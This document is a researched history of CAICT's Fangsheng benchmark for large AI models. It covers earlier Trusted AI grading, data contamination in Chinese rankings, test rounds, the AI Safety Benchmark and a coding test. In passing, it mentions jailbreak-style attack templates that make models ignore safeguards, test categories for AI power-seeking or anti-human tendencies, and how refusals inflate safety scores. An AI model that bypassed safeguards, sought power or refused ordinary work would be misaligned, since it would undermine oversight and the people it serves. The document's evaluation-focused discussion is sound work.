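# The origins and launch of Fangsheng, CAICT's benchmark system for large AI models

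## Before 2023: CAICT, its industry alliance and their early AI evaluations

Fangsheng (方升, FactTesting in English) is a Chinese benchmark system for large AI models, the pre-trained models behind products such as chatbots. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that testers apply to every model so they can compare the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), built Fangsheng with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) around the end of 2023.

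Published accounts differ on who they credit for Fangsheng. Baidu Tech Salon's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)* credits AIIA with building and releasing the system, and Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal* dates the alliance's work on it from 2024. ITBear's *方升-Code2.0发布* (2026), a trade-site report on a new coding test in the series, credits CAICT and does not mention the alliance. CAICT runs AIIA, so the accounts disagree less than they appear to.

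### The institute, the alliance and the laboratory

CAICT is a think tank backed by MIIT. Its experts publish articles that set out the ministry's view of current technology questions, and they contribute to policy and legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the American and British AI Safety Institutes. The survey lists CAICT among the five most promising counterparts and recommends both it and the Shanghai AI Lab for work on evaluations.

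AIIA brings together private companies, universities and other organisations interested in AI. A 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which the survey cites, counted more than 500 members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. CAICT leads the alliance and supplies its secretariat. In July 2025 Yu Xiaohui was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a news item on a set of AI safety commitments. Several of AIIA's working groups, including those on safety governance, ethics and law, are joint ventures with CAICT.

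In 2019 the alliance wrote a "joint pledge" of self-discipline for its industry, with broad principles such as enhancing well-being and keeping AI systems secure and controllable. Companies also agreed to help write standards that would put the principles into effect. This gave CAICT a channel that a government institute does not have by itself, through which companies could endorse the documents that CAICT would later test against. It also meant that CAICT both convened the companies and graded their products.

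A third body, the MIIT Key Laboratory for AI Critical Technology and Applications Evaluation, sits inside CAICT and did much of the practical work. Ministry key laboratories carry out research under a ministry's direction and rank below the better-known State Key Laboratories. An expert consulted for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* described the laboratory as handling technical implementation under CAICT's management, and every description of its work that the survey found mentioned CAICT prominently. Companies that wanted a CAICT evaluation registered on the laboratory's website, which is a subdomain of AIIA's.

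At least two CAICT departments have worked on large-model evaluation or related research. *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a December 2023 research report on trustworthy large models by CAICT and the AI company SenseTime, lists the Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute as its author from CAICT. By January 2025 the Institute of Artificial Intelligence was leading a new round of product evaluations. It was also in charge of Fangsheng's coding test in September 2026, when Cao Feng, head of the institute's platform and engineering department, presented the new version.

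### The Trusted AI evaluations

CAICT has evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018. From 2021 it did so under the label "Trusted AI" (可信AI, sometimes translated as "trustworthy AI"). A company submits a product, CAICT checks it against a written standard, and the company gets a result it can show to customers.

The 2021 programme had three branches. Two of them, product service testing and application maturity, seem to have mainly assessed usefulness, such as the quality of a machine translation service. Much of CAICT's certification was therefore about whether a product worked, despite the word "trusted" in the programme's name. The third branch, "trustworthiness risk evaluation", had many categories on content governance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could not establish what kind of content this branch targeted, and judged that the 2021 evaluations had limited relevance to safety.

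According to its registration page, the programme covered 107 products and services from more than 60 companies in 2021, with a running total of almost 300 products. CAICT opened the second batch of 2021 that September and an eighth batch in February 2023. Several experts said in the survey that commercial incentives were an important reason for taking part.

In June 2022 AIIA extended this routine to large models, announcing an "industry-grade" evaluation system for them under the Trusted AI heading. By July 2023 the programme was describing a family of Trusted AI standards for large models. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and younger firms such as Zhipu and MiniMax.

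CAICT's research moved towards risk over the same period, though the clearest examples come from the last weeks before Fangsheng. Its *Blue Paper on Large Model Governance* of November 2023 covered sexist stereotypes in model outputs, help with writing code for cyberattacks, and the possibility that humans lose control of AI systems. The report with SenseTime followed a month later. Work on it had begun in September 2023 and included interviews with developers of large models and companies that build services on them. The report listed the risks as security holes, privacy leaks, vulnerability to attack, bias, infringement and misuse. The ministry's key laboratory supported the work, and Ant Group, Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were the main contributors.

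### The standards behind the grades

One of the earliest documents to set criteria for grading large models is AIIA/PG 0074-2022, an alliance document whose title translates as *Technical and Application Evaluation Methods for Large-Scale Pre-trained Models*. Its Part 4 sets trustworthiness requirements. The document's number dates it to 2022, the year AIIA announced its evaluation system for large models, and it covers the same subject. It probably supplied part of that system's written basis, but this is an inference from the date and the title.

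In March 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued a standard for large models, T/ISC 0076-2025, which incorporates the 2022 text of Part 4. T/ISC 0076 is a group standard, which in China means a voluntary standard from an association or alliance. The state issues national standards, which carry the prefix GB. Two weeks before T/ISC 0076, it had issued one on the same subject, SAMR and SAC's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), which sets out testing metrics and methods.

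T/ISC 0076, the Internet Society of China's *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025), requires large-model systems to be secure and trustworthy in five areas. For four of them it sets no requirements of its own and instead cites AIIA's Part 4: section 6 for infrastructure, section 7 for data, section 8 for the model and section 9 for the service. The fifth area, content, has no such reference. Because the citation is dated, only the 2022 edition applies, even if AIIA has since revised it. A developer following the new standard in 2025 was therefore working to trust requirements from the year ChatGPT was released. CAICT was one of the drafting organisations, alongside China Mobile, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

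### Grading a product and scoring a model

Under conformity grading, the method of the Trusted AI programme, an assessor checks whether a product meets each requirement on a list and awards a pass or a level. Benchmarking gives a model a numerical score on a set of questions. If a standard requires 75 per cent accuracy at sorting texts into categories, models that reach 76 and 95 per cent both get the same mark, although their benchmark scores would differ by 19 points.

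T/ISC 0076 contains both pass-or-fail requirements and scored tests. The requirements are in its technical chapter. For example, the system must support at least one method of pre-training and must be able to handle an interruption in training. The requirements also cover everything around the model, including chips, storage and network connections. The evaluation chapter covers only the model and assigns a metric to each task. For text classification, the metric is accuracy, the share of items that the model classifies correctly. For translation, the metrics include BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the output matches a reference translation. Where a formula is unsuitable, human raters score qualities such as relevance and coherence from 1 to 5.

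For safety, the evaluation chapter again relies mostly on yes-or-no questions. Eleven of its thirteen safety items are only checks of whether the model "supports" something, such as resistance to noisy inputs, disclosure of basic facts about the model, a mechanism to protect fairness, or a log of versions. The other two are measured numerically. They are the share of attacks that succeed and the reliability of generated content, for which the standard suggests a metric that breaks a long text into single facts and counts how many of them a trusted source supports. A yes-or-no question is enough to check whether a developer keeps logs, but it is a weak test of robustness, because nearly every model resists some attacks and gives way to others, and a "yes" doesn't show the proportion.

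Even so, the scored part of T/ISC 0076 is not a benchmark. The standard tells the tester to choose suitable datasets, and its appendix describes well-known ones, such as GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, and C-Eval, with 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. It then has the tester combine the task results, typically as a weighted average:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

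Here each s is the result on one task and each w is that task's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The tester sets the weights according to the priority of the tasks, and this choice can change which model wins. For example, model A might score 90 on understanding and 60 on reasoning, while model B scores 70 and 80. A wins by 78 to 74 if understanding has a weight of 0.6, but B wins by 76 to 72 if reasoning does. Two laboratories could therefore follow the standard exactly and publish opposite rankings. Preventing this requires a fixed set of questions with fixed weights, which a benchmark provides.

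SenseTime's 2025 result is a well-documented example of the older grading method, although it came after Fangsheng. In January 2025 CAICT launched its first Trusted AI evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. SenseTime announced in *A First in China* (2025) that its SenseNova model had earned "Level 4+", the highest rating available. By SenseTime's account, more than 60 organisations had jointly developed the standard, and the assessment had over 30 indicators in four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing).

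Test questions cannot measure some of those indicators. SenseTime reported strong results on coverage across industries, adaptability to different scenarios and ease of use, which are properties of a product and its market. Other indicators, such as comprehension across text and images, could well have involved test questions, so grading and benchmarking may overlap in method, but their results differ. SenseTime published a level and no scores, so readers cannot tell by how much SenseNova exceeded the requirements or how a competitor would have done. Being the first model in China to reach the top level also means less than it seems to, since this was the first round.

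SenseTime, too, had ties to its examiner, having written the 2023 report on trustworthy models with CAICT. Nothing suggests that the grade was undeserved. But the Trusted AI programme depended on companies that helped to write the research and the standards and then took notice of the grades, so a rating is best read as evidence that a product meets requirements the industry itself agreed on.

### What carried over to Fangsheng

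*Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the same three bodies, CAICT, AIIA and the ministry's key laboratory, as participants in both Fangsheng and the earlier evaluations of large models.

The survey goes further and suggests that Fangsheng is the direct successor to an earlier CAICT evaluation platform. In its account, CAICT launched version 1.0 in 2022 and version 2.0 in 2023, under other names, and Fangsheng "appears to be" version 3.0. This is the survey's interpretation, not a statement by CAICT, and it fits poorly with the later history of the Trusted AI programme. In March 2024, about three months after Fangsheng came out, CAICT announced another upgrade of the Trusted AI evaluation system for large models, and in January 2025 it opened the multimodal round in which SenseTime took part. If Fangsheng had been the next version of that system, CAICT would probably have folded the old programme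 into it. It more likely added a benchmark alongside its grading service and kept both. The figure of more than 60 evaluated models comes from the March 2024 announcement, so it probably counts products that went through Trusted AI grading and is weak evidence of how many models Fangsheng had tested.

The 2025 standard T/ISC 0076 cites AIIA's 2022 trust requirements, and CAICT was involved in both. This documented link does not include Fangsheng. CAICT may have drawn on the 2022 requirements when it chose what Fangsheng should test, and it would have been odd to ignore them, but the citation is not evidence that it used them.

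It is also a guess that the same staff worked on Fangsheng and CAICT's earlier evaluations. ITBear names two members of the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in connection with Fangsheng's 2026 coding test, Cao Feng and the senior business manager Qin Sisi, but gives only their current posts. The survey argues that Fangsheng grew out of CAICT's earlier work, but identifies no shared staff or reused test questions.

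## 2023 to 2024: the case for a common benchmark, and the launch

China Daily (2024) reported that by October 2023 more than 250 Chinese companies and academic institutions had developed large models with over a billion parameters each. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) Benchmarks could rank these models against each other, which Trusted AI grades could not do. Chinese researchers, investors and media produced a great many benchmarks in 2023.

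### The rankings of 2023

At least five Chinese benchmarks for large models appeared between April and June 2023: MMCU, SuperCLUE, C-Eval, FlagEval and CMMLU. C-Eval and CMMLU both use multiple-choice questions, as *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) notes. SuperCLUE came from a team of university researchers, many of them from Westlake University. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, published four issues on SuperCLUE in about a year, the fourth being *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. FlagEval belongs to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed institute that also develops models.

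The investment fund ZhenFund also released a benchmark, called Z-Bench. About two months later, in May, it published *How Fast is the Progress of Domestic Large-Scale Models* (2023), with results for ten models. Alibaba, SenseTime, iFlytek, the start-up MiniMax and Fudan University had all joined the field in those two months.

The scores were hard to compare, even within a single ranking. A submission dated 25 June 2023 put ChatGLM2, a model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, at the top of the C-Eval leaderboard with an average of 71.1 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. The C-Eval team had run the GPT-4 test itself, but the ChatGLM2 score came from a user submission. Submitters could also choose how to ask the questions. In a zero-shot test the model sees only the question, while in a few-shot test it first sees several solved examples, which can change the result. Where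 the C-Eval team had tried both on a model, it published the higher average. Readers could click on a model to see its prompt format, but the ranking still put results from different procedures in one column. The average also did not show that ChatGLM2 scored 50 on the harder questions, 21 points lower.

In June 2023, Xinhua Institute, the research institute of the state news agency Xinhua, published *人工智能大模型体验报告*, a report on the experience of using Chinese large models. The institute's enterprise research centre put 300 questions to the models and scored them on basic ability, intelligence, emotional intelligence and usefulness at work. It warned that limits on time and testing conditions made some subjectivity unavoidable.

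In August the centre published a second edition, Xinhua Institute's *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (2023). The centre now asked 500 questions, compared the models with people who had a higher education, weighted the four dimensions by their practical value, and brought in outside experts, including some from Peking University. iFlytek's SparkDesk came first overall and led on intelligence and usefulness at work, according to Ma's *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models* (2023). Baidu's model led on basic ability, and SenseTime's did well on emotional intelligence.

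The centre also concluded that Chinese models had improved markedly since June. They may well have improved, but the centre changed the questions, weights and graders in the same two months, so comparing the two editions cannot distinguish improvements in the models from the effects of changing the test.

ChatGLM2 led one prominent ranking, C-Eval, in June, and SparkDesk led another, by Xinhua, in August. Both results could be right, because C-Eval tested knowledge with exam questions while Xinhua's experts judged answers to a wider mix of tasks, but the developers of both models could advertise first place.

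### A national standard, and its slow progress

The official response began at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 7 July 2023, when China launched work on a national standard for testing large models, according to *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023). The organisers also announced the country's first standardisation team for large models, under the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, a name that the Shanghai AI Lab uses in some standards work. Qiao Yu, an assistant director of the lab, became the team's leader. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the other members as Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360 and China Mobile.

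CAICT was not among the seven, but it was already working with the team's leader, the Shanghai AI Lab. On 6 July, one day before the Shanghai announcement, a news report covered the opening of their joint centre for testing and verifying large models. The centre's five areas of work included capability evaluation and a series of standards. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, its main goal was to promote the development of large models, particularly in Shanghai. CAICT could thus work on the subject without being part of the national team.

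A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45288.2, took effect on 28 February 2025, nearly twenty months later. The state bodies SAMR and SAC issued it, with separate metrics for understanding and generation. The Shanghai AI Lab had contributed to draft national standards on general requirements and evaluation methods for pre-trained models, which were open for public comment in late 2024. GB/T 45288.2 covers evaluation methods, and the match in subject and timing makes it likely, though not certain, that the standard is the Shanghai team's work.

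At the end of 2023, a team was in place to draft an official standard for a common test, but there was no standard yet. CAICT could move faster with a benchmark because it could choose the questions and start testing without waiting for public comment on a national standard.

### Data contamination

The 2023 rankings were also vulnerable to data contamination, which a shared procedure would not have fixed. Contamination occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers, and its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

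The most direct check is to compare the test questions with the training data and report the overlap, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. OpenCompass' *Data Contamination Assessment*, part of the documentation for the Shanghai AI Lab's testing platform, says this rarely works today because open-source developers often publish a model's parameters but not its training data. Outside testers then have nothing to compare the questions with.

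Contamination can also make a model worse. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* describes a 2023 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues found that a model with benchmark data in its pre-training did better on that benchmark but worse on unrelated tasks. A developer who trained on test questions to climb a ranking could therefore end up with a poorer product.

Observers suspected something similar in China. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some Chinese models were very competitive with GPT-4 on tests of subject knowledge, and that earlier researchers had raised contamination as a possible explanation. A Chinese commentary of 27 December 2023 claimed in its title that domestic models had found a "shortcut" to surpassing GPT-4. Mina Narayanan, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging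 Technology, discussed the commentary in ETO's *Scout editors picks volume 6*, a digest of Chinese technology news, and observed that assessments of highly capable models tend to focus on well-known public benchmarks. These suspicions don't prove that any particular developer trained on test questions, but they explain why high scores on public tests had begun to lose their value as evidence.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the test has leaked. Suppose a model answers a share p of new questions correctly and a share m of the questions it saw in training. If a share c of the test was in its training data, its expected score is:

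score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

A hypothetical model that correctly answers 60 per cent of new questions and every memorised question would score 60 on a test with no leaked questions. If 30 per cent of the questions had leaked, it would score 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72. If the whole test had leaked, it would score 100 with no change in its ability.

One remedy is to change the questions. *CLEVA* (2023) describes a platform for testing Chinese models. Its developers newly wrote or collected a large share of the questions, drew a unique subset of the bank for each leaderboard round, and ran the models through one standard workflow. They tried it on 23 Chinese models.

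Suppose the bank holds 1,000 questions and each round uses 100. After the first round, all 100 questions leak and the developer of the same invented model trains on them. If the second round draws only from the 900 unused questions, c is zero and the model scores 60 again. If it draws at random from all 1,000, about ten old questions will turn up, c is about 0.1, and the model scores about 64, so even this weaker rule removes most of the inflation.

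The method has drawbacks. At 100 questions a round, the bank runs out after ten rounds unless someone keeps writing new ones. Scores from different rounds are also harder to compare, because an unchanged model might fall from 60 to 55 if the second set of questions is harder. The ranking within a round remains fair, since every model gets the same questions. Outsiders also cannot check whether the questions in a secret bank are sound or the answers correct, so they have to trust the organisation that keeps it.

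That need for trust is an argument for giving the job to an established institute such as CAICT, but it is also a reason to ask how independent the institute is from the companies it tests. Contamination continued to inflate scores after the 2023 generation of benchmarks. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and listed this among the field's main faults.

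### Why CAICT wanted its own system

CAICT described Fangsheng in detail in *大模型基准测试体系研究报告*, a 2024 research report on benchmark systems for large models. The report gives the system four key purposes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* discusses only one of them, helping the government regulate AI. CAICT calls the latent safety risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who fears that AI could take over from humanity.

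CAICT published this about six months after it announced Fangsheng, which raises the possibility that it added the argument afterwards. Its documents from late 2023 suggest otherwise:

- In October 2023 AIIA announced "Deep Alignment", a project with CAICT to write a guide and build databases and tools for assessing whether models act in line with human values. The announcement linked the project to the release of ChatGPT. By late 2024 *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had found no output from it.
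- In November CAICT's *Blue Paper on Large Model Governance* relayed warnings from researchers that powerful models could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth. It recommended that experts from different countries explore testing and evaluation methods together.
- In December CAICT's white paper on global digital governance referred to concerns that AI might pose an extinction risk, without discussing them in detail.

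So CAICT was writing about extreme risks, and about testing as one way to address them, before Fangsheng came out. Those risks don't necessarily justify a common benchmark. Hinton is concerned about systems that escape human control. A question-and-answer test records what a model writes in response to questions, which is at best indirect evidence of how it would behave with more power and less supervision.

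A common benchmark could also help regulators compare providers' test results, whether or not Hinton's warning is right. In February 2024 TC260, a cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, published requirements for security evaluations that providers of generative AI services must carry out. The tests cover bias, privacy violations and political control over generated content. Officials would have trouble comparing the results if each provider chose its own questions.

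The C-Eval leaderboard shows that inconsistent methods were a real problem in the 2023 rankings. A single tester that runs every model under the same conditions would remove much of that problem. But CLEVA already had a standard workflow, so the field needed a new technique less than it needed a test that rival companies would all accept. CAICT's ministry backing and its role in AIIA gave it an advantage over a university team in providing one.

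The argument for a common benchmark is weaker on contamination, because new questions limit leaks however many benchmarks there are. If anything, a single dominant test gives developers a stronger reason to train for it, since a good result would count for more than first place on any of a dozen rankings. A common benchmark therefore needs better protection than the tests it replaces.

Another complaint about exam-style tests is that they differ from the work companies do with models. A model that passes a history paper may still be poor at handling an insurance claim. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告* (2024), its report on AI development that December, described AI spreading through product design, manufacturing, marketing and management, none of which a general-knowledge exam covers well. Xinhua's centre had already tried to address this by scoring usefulness at work and weighting its results by practical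 value, so CAICT would not have been the first. But CAICT had graded commercial products since 2018, which gave it more experience to draw on than most benchmark designers had.

### Dating the launch

CAICT announced Fangsheng no later than 2 January 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a notice of the release published that day on a science site run by the news portal China.com.cn. Because 2 January was the first working day after the New Year holiday, CAICT probably made the announcement in the last days of December 2023. The survey does not name a launch event, any speakers or the CAICT department in charge.

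It is harder to tell how early CAICT began using the Fangsheng name. In July 2023 it was still presenting its large-model work under the Trusted AI name. If Fangsheng grew out of that work, as the survey suggests, CAICT introduced the new name in the following six months.

Baidu's accounts give a later date because they describe a different step. According to Baidu Geek Talk, AIIA had built the benchmark "since 2024" and completed six rounds of monitoring by the time it released its results for the first quarter of 2025. January 2024 to March 2025 covers only five quarters, so either the alliance sometimes ran more than one round in a quarter, or it counted a trial round from the end of 2023. Either explanation would fit an announcement around New Year and regular testing during 2024.

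CAICT's research report came later still. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* dates it to June 2024 in one place and July in another, and the file's URL on CAICT's website contains the date 11 July. CAICT probably finished the text in June and put it online in July. Fangsheng can therefore be dated either to its announcement at the turn of 2023 and 2024 or to its full description in mid-2024.

### The partners, the name and the design

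CAICT published Fangsheng with AIIA, BAAI, Tianjin University and the State Key Laboratory for Cognitive Intelligence. BAAI already had FlagEval, one of the five benchmarks from the spring of 2023. It also had its own models, so, like the companies in AIIA, it was helping to build a test that might be used on its own products. Tianjin University had researchers who worked on contamination. Three of them, Chuang Liu, Renren Jin and Deyi Xiong, wrote the 2024 study of memorisation in Chinese models with one other person, although nothing in the study connects them with Fangsheng.

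According to CAICT's report, the name Fangsheng refers to the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. The name fits CAICT's aim of creating a common benchmark, because traders who use the same measure can compare quantities without arguing about whose container is correct.

Fangsheng did not replace the other benchmarks. In January 2024, the month of the notice, Jiang, Li and Miao (2024), of the University of Hong Kong's business school, published another ranking of models in Chinese, *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*. They tested 14 models on general language ability, subject knowledge, and safety and responsibility, using both people and other models as judges. SuperCLUE issued an update in April. BAAI's FlagEval and the Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass also continued, even though BAAI had helped to create Fangsheng and the Shanghai AI Lab shared a testing centre with CAICT.

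CAICT designed Fangsheng to cover more than an exam-style benchmark does. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a comprehensive evaluation of AI products and services that covers capabilities, the maturity of applications and services, and safety. These areas closely resemble the three branches of the 2021 Trusted AI programme, so CAICT may have kept its old division of the subject and added scored tests. Alternatively, the survey may have described the new system and the older platform together.

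The survey's outline gives the scope of the system but not the number of indicators, the size of the question bank or how testers choose questions for each round. It therefore doesn't show whether Fangsheng worked like CLEVA at the start, though CAICT faced the same problem of leaked questions. Safety may have been the least developed part, since CAICT and AIIA first published it separately, as the AI Safety Benchmark, and did not release its first results until April 2024.

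## 2024 to 2026: test rounds, safety tests and rival national benchmarks

By April 2025, AIIA had run six rounds of Fangsheng tests covering more than 200 open-source and proprietary models, according to Baidu Tech Salon. If that total counts each model only once, the rounds averaged over 30 models each, more than the 23 that CLEVA's developers had tested.

### The test rounds and what came out of them

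Wei Kai, head of AIIA's "overall group", presented the results for the first quarter of 2025 at the alliance's plenary meeting in Nanjing on 9 April, Baidu Geek Talk reported. Baidu's Wenxin 4.5 came first in basic abilities, and its Wenxin X1 came first in reasoning. Baidu had released both models on 16 March, so AIIA either tested them within about three weeks or had early access.

Both accounts of the meeting come from Baidu. They report its two first places but give no scores or other companies' rankings, so they don't show how large its lead was.

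In 2025, AIIA also expanded the tests, adding understanding images and other media, generating images and video from text, and early research on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. CAICT published some results in its annual report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026). It concluded from the agent tests that agents could complete more complex tasks than models alone, but its chart labelled the systems with letter codes, A for agents and M for models.

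CAICT reported that the overall ability of the leading group of language models rose 30 per cent between the end of 2024 and December 2025. The group included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. The figure is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because a rise from 50 to 65 and a rise from 70 to 91 are both 30 per cent. If CAICT also replaced questions during the year, it must have had some way of linking the old scale to the new one.

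CAICT also found that leading Chinese models matched foreign ones in basic abilities but were clearly behind in reasoning. This finding is more believable because it is an unwelcome one for a Chinese state institute to publish. It seems inconsistent with Baidu's first place in reasoning that spring, but the Nanjing ranking may have covered only Chinese models, or the gap may have opened later in the year.

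According to the January report, Fangsheng 3.0 has four parts: a system of indicators, test methods, datasets and tools. But neither CAICT's text nor Baidu's accounts give the questions, weights or prompts used to produce the scores.

SuperCLUE published more about its July 2026 ranking of 12 Chinese models. Kuai Keji (快科技), in *中文大模型谁最强* (2026), gave the weights of all six areas and the leading scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max won with 71.48 points, ahead of Kimi-K3 with 70.68. Coding by agents counted for 25 per cent of the total, and there Kimi led by 75.79 to 68.42. It follows that Kimi averaged about 69.0 on the other five areas and Qwen about 72.5. If w is the weight of coding and the other weights keep their proportions, Kimi comes out ahead when

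75.79w + 69.0(1 − w) > 68.42w + 72.5(1 − w)

which is true once w passes about 0.32. A software company that cares mainly about code can therefore work out that Kimi is the better choice for it. Nobody could do this with the Fangsheng results that Baidu reported. Secrecy about questions has a good reason, since it protects against contamination, but AIIA could release weights and scores without giving away a single answer.

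### The AI Safety Benchmark

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT and AIIA's safety governance committee had launched by April 2024, as part of Fangsheng. In January 2026, however, CAICT described the safety benchmark in addition to Fangsheng, with its own framework and its own group of more than 30 partners. CAICT's later description is better evidence of how it runs the two, so the safety results are best read separately from the Fangsheng rankings.

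The benchmark began with 400,000 questions in Chinese, covering text, images and video. By January 2026 it had over a million items and more than 80 templates for attacks, such as prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Its categories in August 2024 were:

- **Social ethics:** bias, mental and physical health, insults and hatred, public order and morality, and "AI consciousness".
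- **Data security:** personal privacy and corporate secrets.
- **Bottom lines and red lines:** politically sensitive content and illegal content.

"AI consciousness" has two parts, "anti-human inclinations" and a phrase that Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, translates as "appeal for power" and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" are both pronounced *quánlì*. CAICT's graphic used the characters for "rights", but this could have been a typing error, as the graphic contained two other obvious ones. The survey uses "rights" because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase for AI systems that ask humans for rights. The choice matters because a test for power-seeking would be closer to the fear of losing control of AI that CAICT cited when it argued for Fangsheng. The survey's list of the 12 question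 types in the first round includes anti-human tendencies but not appeals for either rights or power.

That round put 7,343 questions to eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5, SenseTime's Sensechat and Meta's Llama 2. CAICT gave each model two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts refusals:

responsibility = good answers ÷ all questions

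safety = (good answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

Suppose one model gives 700 good answers to 1,000 questions, refuses 200 and fails 100. It scores 70 for responsibility and 90 for safety. Another gives 500 good answers, refuses 450 and fails 50, so it scores 50 and 95. The second model is safer but much less useful. A model that refused every question would score 100 for safety but zero for responsibility, so the two scores together reveal excessive refusal that a safety score alone would reward. CAICT named the eight models but did not disclose which scores belonged to which model, so customers could not use the scores to choose between products.

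In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding compared the benchmark with two other Chinese safety tests and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". CAICT published new results every quarter, while SuperCLUE's safety test had last added models in January 2024 and Flames, from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against various attacks.

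Ding also thought the scope was shrinking, because the update for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to present false statements as fact. CAICT's later governance report included hallucination results for fifteen models. Their rates varied widely but were all above 10 per cent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

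Ding withdrew his judgement about scope in 2026, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed. In July 2025 CAICT had released safety results for fifteen models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT named the developers of these models, although Ding found that it anonymised most of its results.

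In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It also reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output had risen by 200 per cent under attack. This means the rate tripled, but how serious that is depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 10 to 30 per cent would be a bigger problem than one from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent.

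For 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for safety tests in June and July, after which it would publicise the results and issue certificates. The tests fall into five categories: the internal safety of AI, platforms, applications, the use of AI for security, and infrastructure. They include checks on AI smartphones and on the trustworthiness of platforms for developing models. These tests look much like the Trusted AI programme. The safety work seems to have grown by moving towards certification, which suits companies but may give outsiders less information than scores would.

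### Gaming the tests, and the coding benchmark

Doubts about rankings persisted in 2026. Lei (2026), in *大模型榜单，能不能信？*, described two ways Chinese developers train for tests. Some use the original questions or lightly altered copies. Others break a test down into the points it examines and generate new training material on each. Fresh questions defeat the first method but only partly the second, because the generated material still resembles the real test.

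Many tests have also become too easy. *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (Alter, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the tracking site BenchLM counted 295 widely used benchmarks scored out of 100, and that the leading model had passed 90 on 105 of them. At that level, a gap of a point or two may come from chance or the wording of the prompt.

CAICT conceded much of this in its January report, in a list of problems facing model testing worldwide. It acknowledged that cheating on leaderboards exists and that methods for detecting contamination are immature. Testers still depend on watermarks to prove that a company has repackaged another developer's model. CAICT also wrote that most testing still resembles an exam and is far from real use. It did not exempt Fangsheng from these complaints or explain how Fangsheng deals with them.

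Its most specific response was Fangsheng-Code 2.0, which it released in September 2026 at China's international services trade fair in Beijing. According to ITBear, Cao Feng of CAICT said existing coding tests used tasks remote from real development and data of uneven quality, and judged models on too few criteria. Peng Xin, a computer scientist at Fudan University, said most of them worked as contests of ability and were poor at showing whether a model could handle a company's actual code.

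The new version has more than 5,000 items from real projects, covering writing code, repairing defects, writing unit tests and interpreting technical documents. CAICT also selected 287 test cases and sorted them into basic, advanced and expert levels. Three of the five kinds of measure are code quality, engineering value and efficiency. Engineering value covers whether the code follows a company's rules, passes automated checks and is easy to maintain. Efficiency covers the amount of code produced in a given time and the resources used. ITBear does not identify the other two or give any model's results.

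The number of cases limits how finely such a test can separate models. For a model that passes a share p of n cases, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.6, this is about 6 percentage points for 287 cases and 1.4 points for 5,000. If CAICT ranks models on the 287 alone, small differences between them will mean little, and differences within one level even less. A few hundred well-chosen tasks can still be more informative than thousands of poor ones, and long engineering tasks are expensive to run.

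An expert involved in the project told ITBear that CAICT had arranged to build data for the new test jointly with several leading technology companies. There is a strong practical case for this, since much of the world's realistic engineering work is in private company code. But a supplier may have trained its own model on the same code. Unlike a leak that reaches every developer and raises all the scores, this would raise only the supplier's score and change the ranking.

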